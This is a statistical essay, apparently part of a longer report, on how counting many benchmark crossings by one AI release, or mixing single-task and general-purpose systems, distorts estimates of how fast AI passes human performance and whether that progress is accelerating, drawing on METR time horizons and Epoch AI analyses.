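AI Impacts' six older traversals therefore contain fewer than six independent observations, and how many depends on how they are grouped. Grouping them by method gives three pairs: chess and draughts (alpha-beta search), Go and StarCraft (DeepMind systems that combined neural networks with learning from play), and the two image tasks (networks that classify pictures). Grouping them by date puts chess and draughts before 2012 and the other four after it. The table applies the formula for the effective number to each grouping.

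| Grouping | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Every system separate | 6 | 6 |
| Three pairs by method | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Before and after 2012 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| All six together, for common hardware | 2.4 | 1.3 |

Members of a broad group usually have less in common than members of a narrow one, so ρ should be smaller in the lower rows of the table. Its real value is almost unknown. The recorded traversal times for the three pairs give an estimate of about 0.7, but with only six numbers the 95% interval runs from below zero to 0.99. The low and high levels also differ from task to task, and anyone who chooses the groups today already knows the durations.

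The older milestones are also not fully independent, but they are less dependent than those passed by a single release. Thirty crossings by one release share the same weights, training run and date, while the six older traversals share some methods and decades of hardware progress. The earlier calculation therefore overstated the evidence from the five older systems by counting them as five independent observations. If their traversal times have a pairwise correlation of 0.3, they are equivalent to about 2.3 independent observations.

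Economists have the same difficulty when they can group people by city or by state. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide for empirical researchers, warns that if the groups are too narrow, the standard errors are wrong even in very large samples. If the groups are too broad, the margins of error become needlessly wide. The guide's simplest advice is to use the broadest feasible level, but that can leave too few groups for the correction to work well. *Testing for the appropriate level of clustering in linear regression models* (2023) offers a statistical test of a narrower level against a broader one that contains it. With only two or three periods of AI history to compare, such a test would have very little information to use.

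A compiler of AI milestones should therefore state how crossings were grouped to calculate the margin of error, and repeat the calculation with crossings grouped by release, by developer and, using assumed values of ρ, by period. For older systems, the compiler should calculate the margin both with each system counted separately and with systems grouped by method. If a finding about AI's speed holds when crossings are grouped by release but fails when they are grouped by developer, it depends on the assumption that one company's releases are independent of each other.

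## How pooling changes estimates of traversal speed

Grouping crossings by release or developer changes the margin of error around an average, but mixing single-task systems and general-purpose models in one list makes the average itself hard to interpret. Such mixtures are common. For example, *4 Charts That Show Why AI Progress Is Unlikely to Slow Down* (Henshall, 2023) illustrated ten years of progress with AI systems beating a Go champion, recognizing images and speech, and passing a business school exam and Amazon's coding interview questions. Separate systems handled Go, images and speech, while ChatGPT passed both the exam and the interview questions.

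### Twelve benchmarks on one chart

A much-copied chart pooling popular benchmarks first appeared in *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021). It shows AI scores rising towards human scores and past them. The paper concludes that AI once took decades to surpass people on a benchmark and now routinely takes a few years. Contextual AI published an updated version by Kiela and three co-authors in 2023. Our World in Data's *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance* shows twelve benchmarks from that version, with scores from 1998 to 2023.

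The chart rescales every score:

scaled score = (X − H)/|S − H|

- X is the AI system's score.
- H is the human score.
- S is the best AI score in the paper that introduced the benchmark.

Every line therefore starts at −1 and reaches 0 when AI matches people. (Our World in Data multiplies by 100, so its lines start at −100.) If the best system scores 45% at launch and people score 90%, a later system that scores 81% gets (81 − 90)/45 = −0.2, so AI has closed four-fifths of the gap.

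This scaling lets very different tests fit on one chart, but it hides the size of the gap. A test on which AI starts at 85% also begins at −1, though AI then needs only five more points to reach 90%. MNIST, a test of reading handwritten digits, is an extreme case. *AI vs. Humans* (Belan and Rao, 2023) used the same data and dated AI's match with people on MNIST to 2018, twenty years after the test appeared. But the best system in 1998 already read more than 99% of the digits correctly, so AI gained less than one percentage point in those twenty years.

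Neither Contextual AI nor Our World in Data names the systems behind the points, but the kind of system is clear for each benchmark.

| Benchmarks | When AI matched people, according to Belan and Rao | Kind of system |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (images), Switchboard (speech), MNIST (handwriting) | 2015, 2017, 2018 | networks trained for one task |
| SQuAD 1.1 and 2.0 (reading), GLUE and SuperGLUE (language understanding) | SQuAD 2018, GLUE 2020, SuperGLUE not listed | language models, such as Google's BERT, trained further on each test's own examples |
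| HellaSwag (common sense), GSM8K (school mathematics), HumanEval (programming), MMLU, BIG-Bench Hard | HellaSwag 2023, GSM8K and HumanEval not yet, the others not listed | general-purpose models given instructions or a few examples |

GPT-4 very probably supplies the last points for four of the five benchmarks in the bottom row. OpenAI reported that it scored 95.3% on HellaSwag, 92% on GSM8K, 67% on HumanEval and 86.4% on MMLU. The higher HumanEval scores that appeared later in 2023 mostly came from software built around GPT-4. The source of the last BIG-Bench Hard point is less certain, since OpenAI did not report a score on that test. On the older benchmarks, the last points come from specialised networks and fine-tuned language models built by many teams.

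GPT-4 scored just below the human scores of 95.6% on HellaSwag, 96.8% on GSM8K and 89.8% on MMLU, so by a strict definition it crossed none of them. Belan and Rao's 2023 date for HellaSwag is probably based on a score 0.3 points below the human one. The chart still shows GPT-4's results as several lines climbing steeply at the same time, so a reader who judges AI's speed by the number of steep lines counts one model several times.

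The dates are also uncertain. Kiela and colleagues wrote that GLUE, published in 2018, saturated within a year. Belan and Rao give a date of 2020, which would mean the same progress took about twice as long.

### Two editions of the Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 used six of Kiela's series in its chart of AI and human performance: MNIST, Switchboard, ImageNet, the two SQuAD tests and GLUE. It added MMLU, BIG-Bench and GPQA from other papers, so two-thirds of the lines come from the older data. The caption includes a warning that some early results came from models that were not general-purpose, but it doesn't identify those points.

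The *International AI Safety Report 2026* avoids this problem in a chart that shows only leading general-purpose systems, from April 2023 to November 2025, on four benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified (programming), MATH and FrontierMath (mathematics) and GPQA Diamond (science). This makes the points comparable in kind but no more independent, because one strong release can raise all four lines. In the caption, the report attributes better mathematics results to a single change of method, training models such as OpenAI's o1 to reason at length.

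### One to two years, sorted by system

Margondai and colleagues leave out chess and Go, and their list of expert baselines covers only 2023 to 2026. Grouping their main examples by system shows how many separate traversals support their interval of one to two years.

| Test | Lower AI score | AI at or above the human mark | Does it give a traversal time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | GPT-4, 39% | OpenAI's o1-preview, then o3 | yes |
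| International Mathematical Olympiad | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, 28 points of 42 | Gemini Deep Think, 35 points | one year, but only from silver to gold |
| Difficult medical cases | none given | Microsoft's diagnostic system, which got its best results using o3 | no |
| GDPval (professional work) | models from 2024 | none by 2025 | no |

The Olympiad comparison also involves different kinds of systems. AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 were built for mathematics and needed experts to translate the problems into formal language. Gemini Deep Think worked in ordinary language, within the time limit for human contestants. In GDPval, professionals compared AI work with that of human experts, and the best model of 2025 matched or beat the experts in just under half of the tasks. Margondai and colleagues treat the roughly threefold improvement since 2024 as the main finding.

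They also include software engineering among the crossings, but they cite a 67-point gain on the programming benchmark SWE-bench without a human score for comparison. In a separate comparison on AI research tasks, the ranking depended on the time limit. With two hours per task, the best AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts, but with 32 hours the humans scored twice as high as the agents.

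GPQA is therefore the only full test of the interval, and the interval's length depends on the dates used. GPT-4's score of 39% was published with the benchmark in November 2023, but OpenAI had released the model that March. The *International AI Safety Report* gives o1-preview's score as 70% in September 2024, just above the lower expert baseline of 69.7%. OpenAI announced o3's score of 87.7%, above the higher baseline of 81.2%, in December 2024.

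| Start | To o1-preview | To o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark published, November 2023 | 10 months | 13 months |
| GPT-4 released, March 2023 | 18 months | 21 months |

So one to two years is about right for GPQA. But all the models in these calculations came from OpenAI, and o3 also produced the medical result, so there is little evidence for "repeatedly". Margondai and colleagues qualify the interval with "where crossings happen", which excludes the tests that AI has not passed.

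### A pooled average that fits nothing

An invented list shows what pooling does to the average itself. It has eight milestones by eight single-task systems, each of which took 20 years, and thirty crossings by one general-purpose release, each of which took two. Pooling them gives an average of

(8 × 20 + 30 × 2)/38 = 5.8 years.

Counting each system once instead gives

(8 × 20 + 1 × 2)/9 = 18 years.

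No task on the list took close to the average of 5.8 years. The usual 95% margin of error around that average, 3.3 to 8.2 years, includes none of the 38 traversal times. The average of 18 years looks closer to a real traversal time only because eight of the nine systems are old, and it doesn't describe either the old systems or the new model.

The choice of summary statistic matters almost as much as the weighting. Someone interested in speed might count a 20-year traversal as 0.05 traversals a year and a two-year traversal as 0.5, average these speeds, and convert the result back into a time.

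| Summary | Each crossing counts once | Each system counts once |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 5.8 years | 18 years |
| Median time | 2 years | 20 years |
| Time implied by the average speed | 2.5 years | 10 years |
| Change in average time if the release had taken a year longer | 0.79 years | 0.11 years |

The last row shows how much each average depends on one training run. If a delay at one company had added a year to each of its model's traversals, the pooled average would have risen by more than nine months, because the same year would have been counted thirty times. Counting the release once cuts the rise to about six weeks.

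The pooled average also depends on how many tests the company runs. If it had tried the same model on 100 tests, each with the same two-year traversal, the average would have fallen to 3.3 years. Progress would have seemed much faster even though nothing about AI had changed.

It is better to report separately the average of 20 years for the eight single-task systems and the average of two years for the one release tested on thirty tasks, with a note that one release can't show how much releases differ. Anyone who needs a single number for a forecast should weight the two averages by the share of future tasks they expect each kind of system to master, and state those weights, rather than let the number of tests already run determine them. If the shares are 90% for general-purpose models and 10% for single-task systems, and the old times still hold, the average is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 20 = 3.8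 years.

### Different stretches of the human range

Separate groups and better weights don't fix every problem with the traversal times. For example, the times cover different distances. AI Impacts' 49-year figure for chess starts at beginner level, while Kiela's lines start at whatever level AI had reached when the benchmark appeared.

Progress in chess can look just as fast if measurement starts late enough. Deep Blue lost a match to Kasparov in February 1996 and won the rematch in May 1997. If a chess benchmark had launched after the first match, with beating Kasparov as the human baseline, its line would have reached zero, the human level, in 15 months.

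The benchmark MATH offers a real comparison. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, AI systems scored around 5% when it appeared in 2021, and o1 reached 94.8% three years later. But 5% is not a human level. The benchmark's creators tested a computer science PhD student, who scored about 40%, and a three-time Olympiad gold medallist, who scored about 90%. Google's Minerva had passed the student by June 2022, and o1 passed the medallist in September 2024, so AI crossed that part of the human range in a little over two years. (The two human marks come from one person each.)

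On GPQA, the low end of the human range is missing. Skilled people from other fields scored 21.9% on the hardest questions, below the 25% expected from random guessing, so any date for the start of the traversal means little.

### Tests built just out of reach

Benchmark designers know roughly what current models can do. They want a test that is hard for AI, but not so hard that every model scores zero for years. Contextual AI describes how researchers built much harder benchmarks because models quickly beat GLUE and SuperGLUE.

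How far above current models designers set the human mark partly determines the traversal time. Ho and colleagues estimated that the leading models gain 0.55 units a year on their ability scale. At that rate, AI would reach a mark set 0.5 units above the best current model in about 11 months, and one set 1.1 units above it in two years. Traversal times therefore reflect both the size of this gap and the speed of AI progress, which are hard to separate without a common scale.

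Some designers even choose questions because a particular model gets them wrong. On Dynabench, people write examples to fool a model, and other people check that the answers are correct. Dynabench's first questions on whether one sentence follows from another came from an earlier project. Models that scored above 90% on older tests scored no higher than 50% in the later rounds of that project.

Selecting questions that a model failed pushes its starting score too low. Suppose a model has a random 70% chance of answering each question correctly on each try, and a designer keeps only the questions it missed on its first try. The model's score at launch is zero. If the designer runs the same model again, it scores about 70%, and a chart would show enormous progress. Real mistakes are less random, but any randomness in them will produce a gain of this kind.

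Contextual AI thinks another change had the opposite effect, making the later curves slightly less steep. Developers usually trained earlier language models on a benchmark's own practice examples before testing them. After GPT-3 in 2020, researchers began to test models with only a few examples or none, which is harder.

### Dates too coarse for short traversals

Belan and Rao give only the year of each match, so the time between a test's publication in 2018 and a match in 2020 could be anything from just over one year to just under three. Gaps between releases add a similar error. Errors of this size matter far more for short traversals than for long ones, so pooling gives the most weight to the times with the largest relative errors.

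### The tests that AI hasn't passed

Leaving out tests that AI has not yet passed makes AI look faster than it is. Suppose ten tests appear on the same day, and AI will take one year to pass the first, two to pass the second, and so on up to ten years for the last. The true average is 5.5 years. After four years, AI has passed only the first four tests, and the average for those is 2.5 years. Grouping them by release does not correct this bias, because the other six tests are not in any group.

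The bias is worse for recent tests. If a test was launched in December 2023, any traversal measured from launch and completed by December 2026 took at most three years, however slowly AI is improving at the test. In chess, a traversal could take half a century and still be counted. Comparing only completed traversals would therefore make recent progress look faster even if AI's speed had never changed.

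Margondai and colleagues list several tasks on which AI still trailed humans. On TheAgentCompany, a set of 175 tasks in a simulated software company, the best agents completed about 30% on their own. Robots succeeded at 12% of real household tasks. Neither result is a crossing, but forecasters can use both to see how long AI has already failed to reach the human baseline.

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 well-known text benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29 of them. They call a benchmark saturated when it no longer separates the best models. They chose not to use human scores, which are often missing or inconsistent, so their measure does not show how models compare with people.

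Their index compares the best model's score, s₁, with the fifth-best, s₅:

saturation = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅)/(standard error of the difference).

The index is near 1 when the five models' scores are too close to tell apart. Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error as if a test with n questions had only √n questions, to keep very large tests from dominating. Two hypothetical tests with 10,000 questions each show why saturation is different from a model passing a human baseline.

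| Best model | Fifth-best model | People | Saturation index | Saturated? | Crossed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 88% | 95% | 0.81 | yes | no |
| 99% | 95% | 80% | 0.06 | no | yes |

The count of 29 is also sensitive to the √n rule. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of questions instead, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order, but only 18.3% kept the same label on a five-step scale from very low to very high. Established benchmarks are also overrepresented in the sample, because those drawn from developers' reports had to appear in at least five. The study therefore can't be used to estimate how many tests AI has yet to pass, but it shows that a compiler who looks only at finished benchmarks would miss a large part of those in use.

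### Counting failures at each release

Statisticians who study survival times face the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. They keep those patients in the data and record that they had not died by then. Someone compiling AI milestones can likewise keep the tests that no model has passed yet, and check at each release which of them the new model passes.

For release i and a test j that no earlier model has passed, a suitable model is

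ln(p_ij/(1 − p_ij)) = a + b·g_i − d_j + u_i

- p_ij is the chance that release i passes the human baseline on test j.
- a sets the general level of that chance.
- g_i is the number of months since the previous release, and b is how much a longer gap helps.
- d_j is the difficulty of test j for AI.
- u_i is the shared effect of release i. It raises or lowers the chance on every open test together, and has an average of zero over all releases.

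Each open test adds one row of data at every release, marked as a pass or a fail, and adds no more rows after its first pass. A test that AI never passes contributes only fails. If one release passes thirty tests at once, a large u_i can account for most of those passes, so they need not count as thirty separate signs of faster progress.

Here is an invented history of forty tests and four releases.

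| Release | Open tests | Passed | Share passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 4 | 10% |
| B | 36 | 2 | 6% |
| C | 34 | 24 | 71% |
| D | 10 | 1 | 10% |

A list of completed crossings would have 31 entries, 24 of them from release C. It would include release B's two successes but not its 34 failures. Grouping the completed crossings by release does not fix this, because a test enters a release's group only if that release passed it. Selecting on the outcome hides the difference between a release that passes most of the open tests and one that passes hardly any.

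Of the 120 attempts in the history, 26% succeeded. If the attempts were independent, the standard error would be 4 percentage points. Averaging the success rates of the four releases instead gives 24%, with a standard error of 16 points. The next release might do as well as C or as badly as B.

The chance that a release passes a test can be converted into an average wait. If every release had a 25% chance of passing and companies released a model every six months, the average wait would be four releases, or two years. Traversal time starts when AI passes the low human level, so the compiler also needs that date.

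Fitting this model to real data would be difficult. It needs each release's results on every test still open, including failures, which companies often leave out of their announcements. Since each test leaves the data once AI passes it, the results give little information about its difficulty, and d_j has to be estimated partly from something else, such as AI's score when the test appeared. Easy tests leave first, and if the model ignores that the remaining tests are harder, later releases will look weaker than they are. With four releases, any estimate of the spread of u_i is mostly guesswork. The model also makes two doubtful assumptions, that successive releases are independent and that a good release helps equally on every test. It can't correct for designers who build tests just beyond what current AI can do.

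### People on the ability scale

Another remedy is to estimate a single ability for each group of people instead of averaging over tests. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab did this by adding groups to Ho and colleagues' ability scale, treating each group as if it were another model with scores on some benchmarks. AI then passes each group once, when the best model's estimated ability exceeds the group's.

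| Group | Estimated ability | When AI passed it |
|---|---|---|
| Average humans | 0.55 | late 2022 |
| Skilled generalists | 1.54 | early 2024 |
| Domain experts | 2.54 | 2025 |
| Committees of domain experts | 2.97 | not by early 2026 |
| Top performers | 4.53 | not by early 2026 |

By this measure, AI went from the level of an average human to that of a domain expert in roughly two and a half years. This is one traversal, however many benchmarks contributed to it, because they all share the same two endpoints. Adding new tests mainly refines the estimated positions of the models and human groups.

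Small changes in the scale can shift the dates substantially. The Lab places skilled generalists just below Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released in March 2024. Ho and colleagues originally estimated the ability of GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 1.60. The two scales are not identical, but if GPT-4 kept that score on the new one, AI would have passed the skilled generalists a year earlier.

The scale also leaves out much of what people do well. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab dropped 8 of 38 benchmarks, such as puzzles and common-sense questions, from its main analysis because they were easy for people and hard for AI. With those benchmarks included, average humans came out as more capable than domain experts because researchers mostly give common-sense tests to ordinary volunteers and science tests to experts, which leaves gaps in the data for both groups. The two and a half years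 therefore apply only to technical and scientific tests on which roughly the same things are hard for humans and AI.

Most groups have only two to four human scores. The domain experts have three, two from GPQA and one from MMLU, and the MMLU score is an estimate by the benchmark's creators. AI passing the domain experts in 2025 is therefore largely the same result as AI passing the human baselines on GPQA, measured on a different scale and dated later. The top performers' level comes from two scores of 90%, one by an Olympiad medallist on MATH and the other by a leading player of a game about recognising places from photographs.

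A later version of the scale, from the end of August 2026, replaces the single ability with four and restores the dropped benchmarks. It gives several traversals instead of one, with very different results.

| Ability | Best models compared with people, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | above every human group |
| Agentic capabilities (long tasks on a computer) | about level with skilled generalists |
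| Fluid intelligence (abstract puzzles) | probably above average humans, below experts |
| Older question-answering tests | unknown, because nobody had run the newest models on them |

The data included only 6% of the possible scores, so to get these results the analysts had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that a company's newer models are usually better than its older ones. Even with these assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, which moved some forecast dates by months and others by years. In those four runs, AI was still below average humans on abstract puzzles.

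The science result also fits poorly with the earlier dates. On the new scale, every model since 2023 is above all the human groups in science, so the traversal was over before the period began. Yet in 2023 GPT-4 scored 33% on the hardest GPQA questions, less than half the experts' score. The difference probably comes from the other tests that define this ability. On one of them, about hazardous chemistry, experts scored 43% and the best model scored 81%. The experts' place on the scale, and therefore the time AI appears to need to reach it, depends heavily on which exams the experts took.

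## How pooling changes estimates of acceleration

Pooling can distort a trend even more than it distorts an average. If progress were accelerating, traversal times would get shorter over the years. In a typical list of milestones, general-purpose models have the shortest times, the most entries and the latest dates, so one release can change the slope of the trend line.

### One batch at the end of the line

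Suppose four single-task systems reached a high human level in 1990, 2000, 2010 and 2020, each after a traversal of 20 years. In 2024 one general-purpose release completes twenty traversals of two years each. A compiler who wants to measure acceleration can fit a straight line to the natural logarithm of traversal time T:

ln(T) = a + b × (crossing year)

If b is negative, traversal times halve every 0.693/|b| years. With all 24 entries, the least-squares slope is

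b = −145.8/1,703 = −0.086,

where the top number adds up each year's distance from the average year times its log time, and the bottom number adds up the squared distances. Traversal times appear to halve every 8 years. The slope is 7.3 times its standard error (t = −7.3), and researchers usually take anything beyond about 2 as evidence of a real trend.

If the release counts once, five points remain and the slope is

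b = −35.0/788.8 = −0.044.

Times now halve every 16 years, and t is −1.3. If there were no real trend, five points would give a t at least that far from zero about 28% of the time. Without the release, the slope is exactly zero, because the four older systems all took 20 years.

| Entries for the 2024 release | Slope | t | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.044 | −1.3 | 15.6 years |
| 5 | −0.075 | −3.4 | 9.3 years |
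| 20 | −0.086 | −7.3 | 8.1 years |
| 100 | −0.089 | −16.8 | 7.8 years |

The slope levels off as entries accumulate, but the t-statistic keeps growing, so a company could make the evidence for acceleration look stronger just by running the same model on more tests.

A routine check for influential data points would miss the problem. Statisticians measure how strongly a point can pull the fitted line towards itself by its leverage:

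h = 1/n + (x − x̄)²/Σ(x − x̄)²

Here n is the number of points, x is the point's year and x̄ is the average year. The average leverage among the 24 entries is 0.083. Each of the twenty crossings from 2024 has a leverage of only 0.048, compared with 0.60 for the single milestone from 1990. But the twenty crossings pull the fitted line in the same direction, and their combined leverage is 0.95 out of a possible 1. Deleting one of them only changes the slope from −0.0856 to −0.0854, while deleting all twenty removes the trend.

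### A step that looks like a slope

The fitted lines also describe a history that never happened.

| Year | Actual traversal time | Line through 24 entries | Line through 5 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 20 years | 41 years | 29 years |
| 2000 | 20 years | 17 years | 19 years |
| 2010 | 20 years | 7.4 years | 12 years |
| 2020 | 20 years | 3.2 years | 7.7 years |
| 2024 | 2 years | 2.2 years | 6.4 years |

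Times stayed the same until a different kind of system arrived, then fell tenfold at once. Both lines instead show AI speeding up steadily for 34 years. Counting the release once weakens this false trend, but the line still shows a gradual change instead of a sudden one.

The difference matters for forecasts. A traversal completed in 2034 would take about 11 months if the line through all 24 entries continued, but still two years if the change was a single step.

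A compiler can allow for a step by adding a term for the kind of system:

ln(T) = a + b × (crossing year) + c × G

G is 1 for general-purpose models and 0 for single-task systems. In the invented list, b becomes 0 and c becomes −2.30, the natural logarithm of one tenth. However, b now depends entirely on the four old systems. The compiler can't tell from one general-purpose release whether general-purpose models are speeding up, and would need releases from several years.

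The six older traversals collected by AI Impacts reveal little about the trend before general-purpose models. Fitting the same line to them gives a halving time of 15 years (t = −1.0). Leaving out ImageNet, whose traversal took three years, lengthens it to 26 years. The low and high human levels also differ between tasks, so even a clear slope would be hard to interpret.

### More tests and more frequent releases

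A chart of total crossings to date has a similar problem. In the invented list, the total goes from 1 to 4 over thirty years and then jumps to 24 in one day. Such a chart can curve upwards even if AI improves at a constant rate, because the number of crossings also depends on how many tests exist.

On the single ability scale described earlier, the number of crossings per year is roughly the yearly gain in ability times the number of human baselines per unit of ability. If AI gains 0.55 units a year and there are 40 baselines per unit, it crosses 22 baselines a year. If researchers publish enough new tests to raise the number of baselines per unit to 80, AI crosses 44 a year without improving any faster.

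More frequent releases can also look like acceleration. Suppose a company's best internal model gains 12 points a year on some index. With one release a year, the public model is on average six months out of date, so it trails the internal model by 6 points. With a release every three months, it trails by 1.5 points on average. In the year of the switch, the average public score rises by 16.5 points instead of 12. The extra 4.5 points come from releasing sooner, and the pace returns to 12 points the following year.

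### METR's time horizon

Giving each release one point avoids counting its tests separately. METR does this with its time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length means how long skilled people take, not how long the model takes. Kwa and colleagues first estimate the horizon from the model's successes and failures:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

- p is the chance that the model completes a task.
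- t is how long people take to complete it.
- h is the model's time horizon.
- β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.
- σ is the S-shaped logistic function used earlier for benchmark scores.

With base-2 logarithms, β is typically about 0.6. A model with a one-hour horizon then has about a 77% chance of completing a 15-minute task and about a 23% chance of completing a four-hour one.

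The second step fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date. The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025. Over the whole period it doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

The interval comes from the resampling of task families, tasks and attempts described earlier, which Kwa and colleagues repeated 10,000 times.

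They also calculated horizons for an 80% success rate, which doubled every 204 days. METR (2026) has since pointed out that the two horizons are not fully independent, so the agreement with 207 days is less reassuring than it looks. Each model's curve has only two adjustable numbers, h and β, so the same fit determines both horizons.

### When shared errors cancel out

Dependence between observations doesn't always weaken an inference. Unusually easy tasks would make every model METR tested look more capable than it is. But if they made every horizon twice as long as it should be, the doubling time would be unchanged.

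The algebra is short. Suppose the measured log horizon of model i is

ℓ_i = a + b·x_i + s + e_i

where x_i is its release date, s is an error shared by all models and e_i is the model's own error. The fitted slope is

Σ(x_i − x̄)ℓ_i / Σ(x_i − x̄)².

In the numerator, s adds s × Σ(x_i − x̄). Differences from an average always add up to zero, so s drops out.

Two models are enough to show the effect on precision. The table assumes that each log horizon has a typical error of one doubling.

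| Correlation between the two errors | Typical error in the average | Typical error in the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 doublings | 1.41 doublings |
| 0.5 | 0.87 doublings | 1.00 doublings |
| 0.9 | 0.97 doublings | 0.45 doublings |

A high correlation makes the average less certain but the difference between models more certain. A trend depends on differences between early and late models, so METR's method benefits from testing all the models on the same tasks.

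The twenty crossings in the invented list get no such benefit, because their shared cause, a single training run, affects only 2024. If that run had gone unusually well, it would have changed the slope by shortening the times at the late end of the line but not at the early end.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how errors in the human completion times affect METR's results. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. ErnestScribbler could not test whether more skilled people attempted the harder tasks, which would make the human times too short mainly for long tasks and could change the doubling time.

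### METR's later estimates

When METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. This is an example of an error that doesn't cancel, because lowering the early points and raising the late ones both made the recent trend steeper.

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
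|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The top right figure uses the old estimates for models from before 2023, which METR did not retest. On the new tasks, the horizon has grown more than twice as fast since 2024 as over the whole period. But the evidence for the recent speed-up is weaker than the evidence for the long trend. Kwa and colleagues had low confidence in their estimate for 2024 and 2025 because it included only seven leading models.

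Part of the speed-up could also come from the time-horizon scale. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. On METR's new tasks, GPT-4's horizon was about three and a half minutes in 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was an hour in early 2025. Leading models therefore passed through this easier range just when progress seemed to speed up.

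The measurements are also weakest in the range of the newest models, where a further acceleration would appear. METR has warned since May 2026, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Of the 31 tasks in the new collection that take people eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and estimated the rest. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) included the difficulty of measuring the newest models in the headline finding of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

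### Similar trends on nine benchmarks

The time horizon covers mainly software work, so METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* looked for the same pattern in other domains. It used published scores on nine existing benchmarks and estimated how long people would need to answer the questions.

| Domain | Time horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, science questions and competition mathematics | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
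| Using a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | different method | about 20 months |

METR found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential. Similar doubling times in software, science and mathematics make it less likely that the original result was due to an unusual choice of software tasks. They are weaker evidence about whether another set of models would have improved at the same rate, because many of the same models provide the data points in each domain. If OpenAI had released o1 six months later, several of the trend lines would have shifted together.

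Tesla's software is the clearest case of a separate system, and it improved several times more slowly than the others. This one exception can't show that the other trends agree only because they share models, since driving differs from answering questions in many ways and METR had to use another method to measure it. But the trends agree most where the systems overlap, and some of the benchmarks test the same domain, such as competition mathematics, so it would be a mistake to count nine benchmarks as nine confirmations.

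The benchmarks may also over-represent areas of fast progress because, as METR notes, people may create benchmarks where they expect AI to improve soon. Many of the benchmarks had no measured human times, and the estimated trends are fairly sensitive to the times assumed instead.

### Four measures and eight curves

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests more directly whether progress has sped up. It uses four measures, each with one score per model: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a rescaled version of Ho and colleagues' ability scale; METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale; an index of mathematics tests; and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

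Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways:

1. Keep only models that beat every earlier release.
2. Keep the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.
3. Record the best available score on every day, so the line stays flat between records.
4. Do the same, but draw a sloping line from each record to the next.

The last method stops a higher frequency of releases from looking like faster progress. Epoch AI's main conclusions were the same under all four.

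It then compared eight curves. The simplest was a single straight line. Another had separate lines for reasoning models, which companies train to reason at length before answering, and other models. A third was a line with at most one bend, and the other five grow steeper in different ways. The most extreme of these five, a hyperbola, reaches infinity on a finite date.

A more flexible curve nearly always fits past data better, so Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted later data. It fitted each curve to the earliest AI models, measured the curve's errors over the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. It also checked whether removing any single observation would change which curve predicted best.

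On three of the four measures, progress had clearly sped up since 2023. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models fit the data best overall. The line for reasoning models had a one-off jump, then a slope two to three times as steep. Several other accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate.

WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and recent training has not emphasised those conditions. Its data also include only about a year of models from before the change, which makes any acceleration hard to detect.

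The three positive results are not independent. The same releases appear in all of them, and the mathematics index uses some of the same tests that Ho and colleagues used to build their ability scale. In their data, that scale predicted 85% of the variation in log time horizons. All three measures also concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check answers and companies can train models on the results. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much in skills where answers are harder to check.

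### One acceleration or two

Epoch AI has since extended the ECI trend to June 2026. The leading reasoning models gained 14 points a year, compared with 6 for the leading non-reasoning models.

nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running collection of comments, added an entry in November 2026 that separates the trend by company. The 2024 speed-up came from OpenAI's models, which then led the index for a while. Anthropic's models show no bend in 2024 but a similar one, of about twofold, in late 2025. On this account each company sped up once, possibly by adopting the same training method at different times. Someone who joined the two bends into one story of the leading models could expect a fourfold acceleration that neither company experienced.

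The explanation is disputed. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR thinks AI help with development probably caused much of Anthropic's gain, though METR had no decisive evidence. METR's estimate uses AECI, Anthropic's own index. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, guesses that Anthropic's index contains more programming and long computer tasks than Epoch AI's, so the two indices may not show acceleration at the same time.

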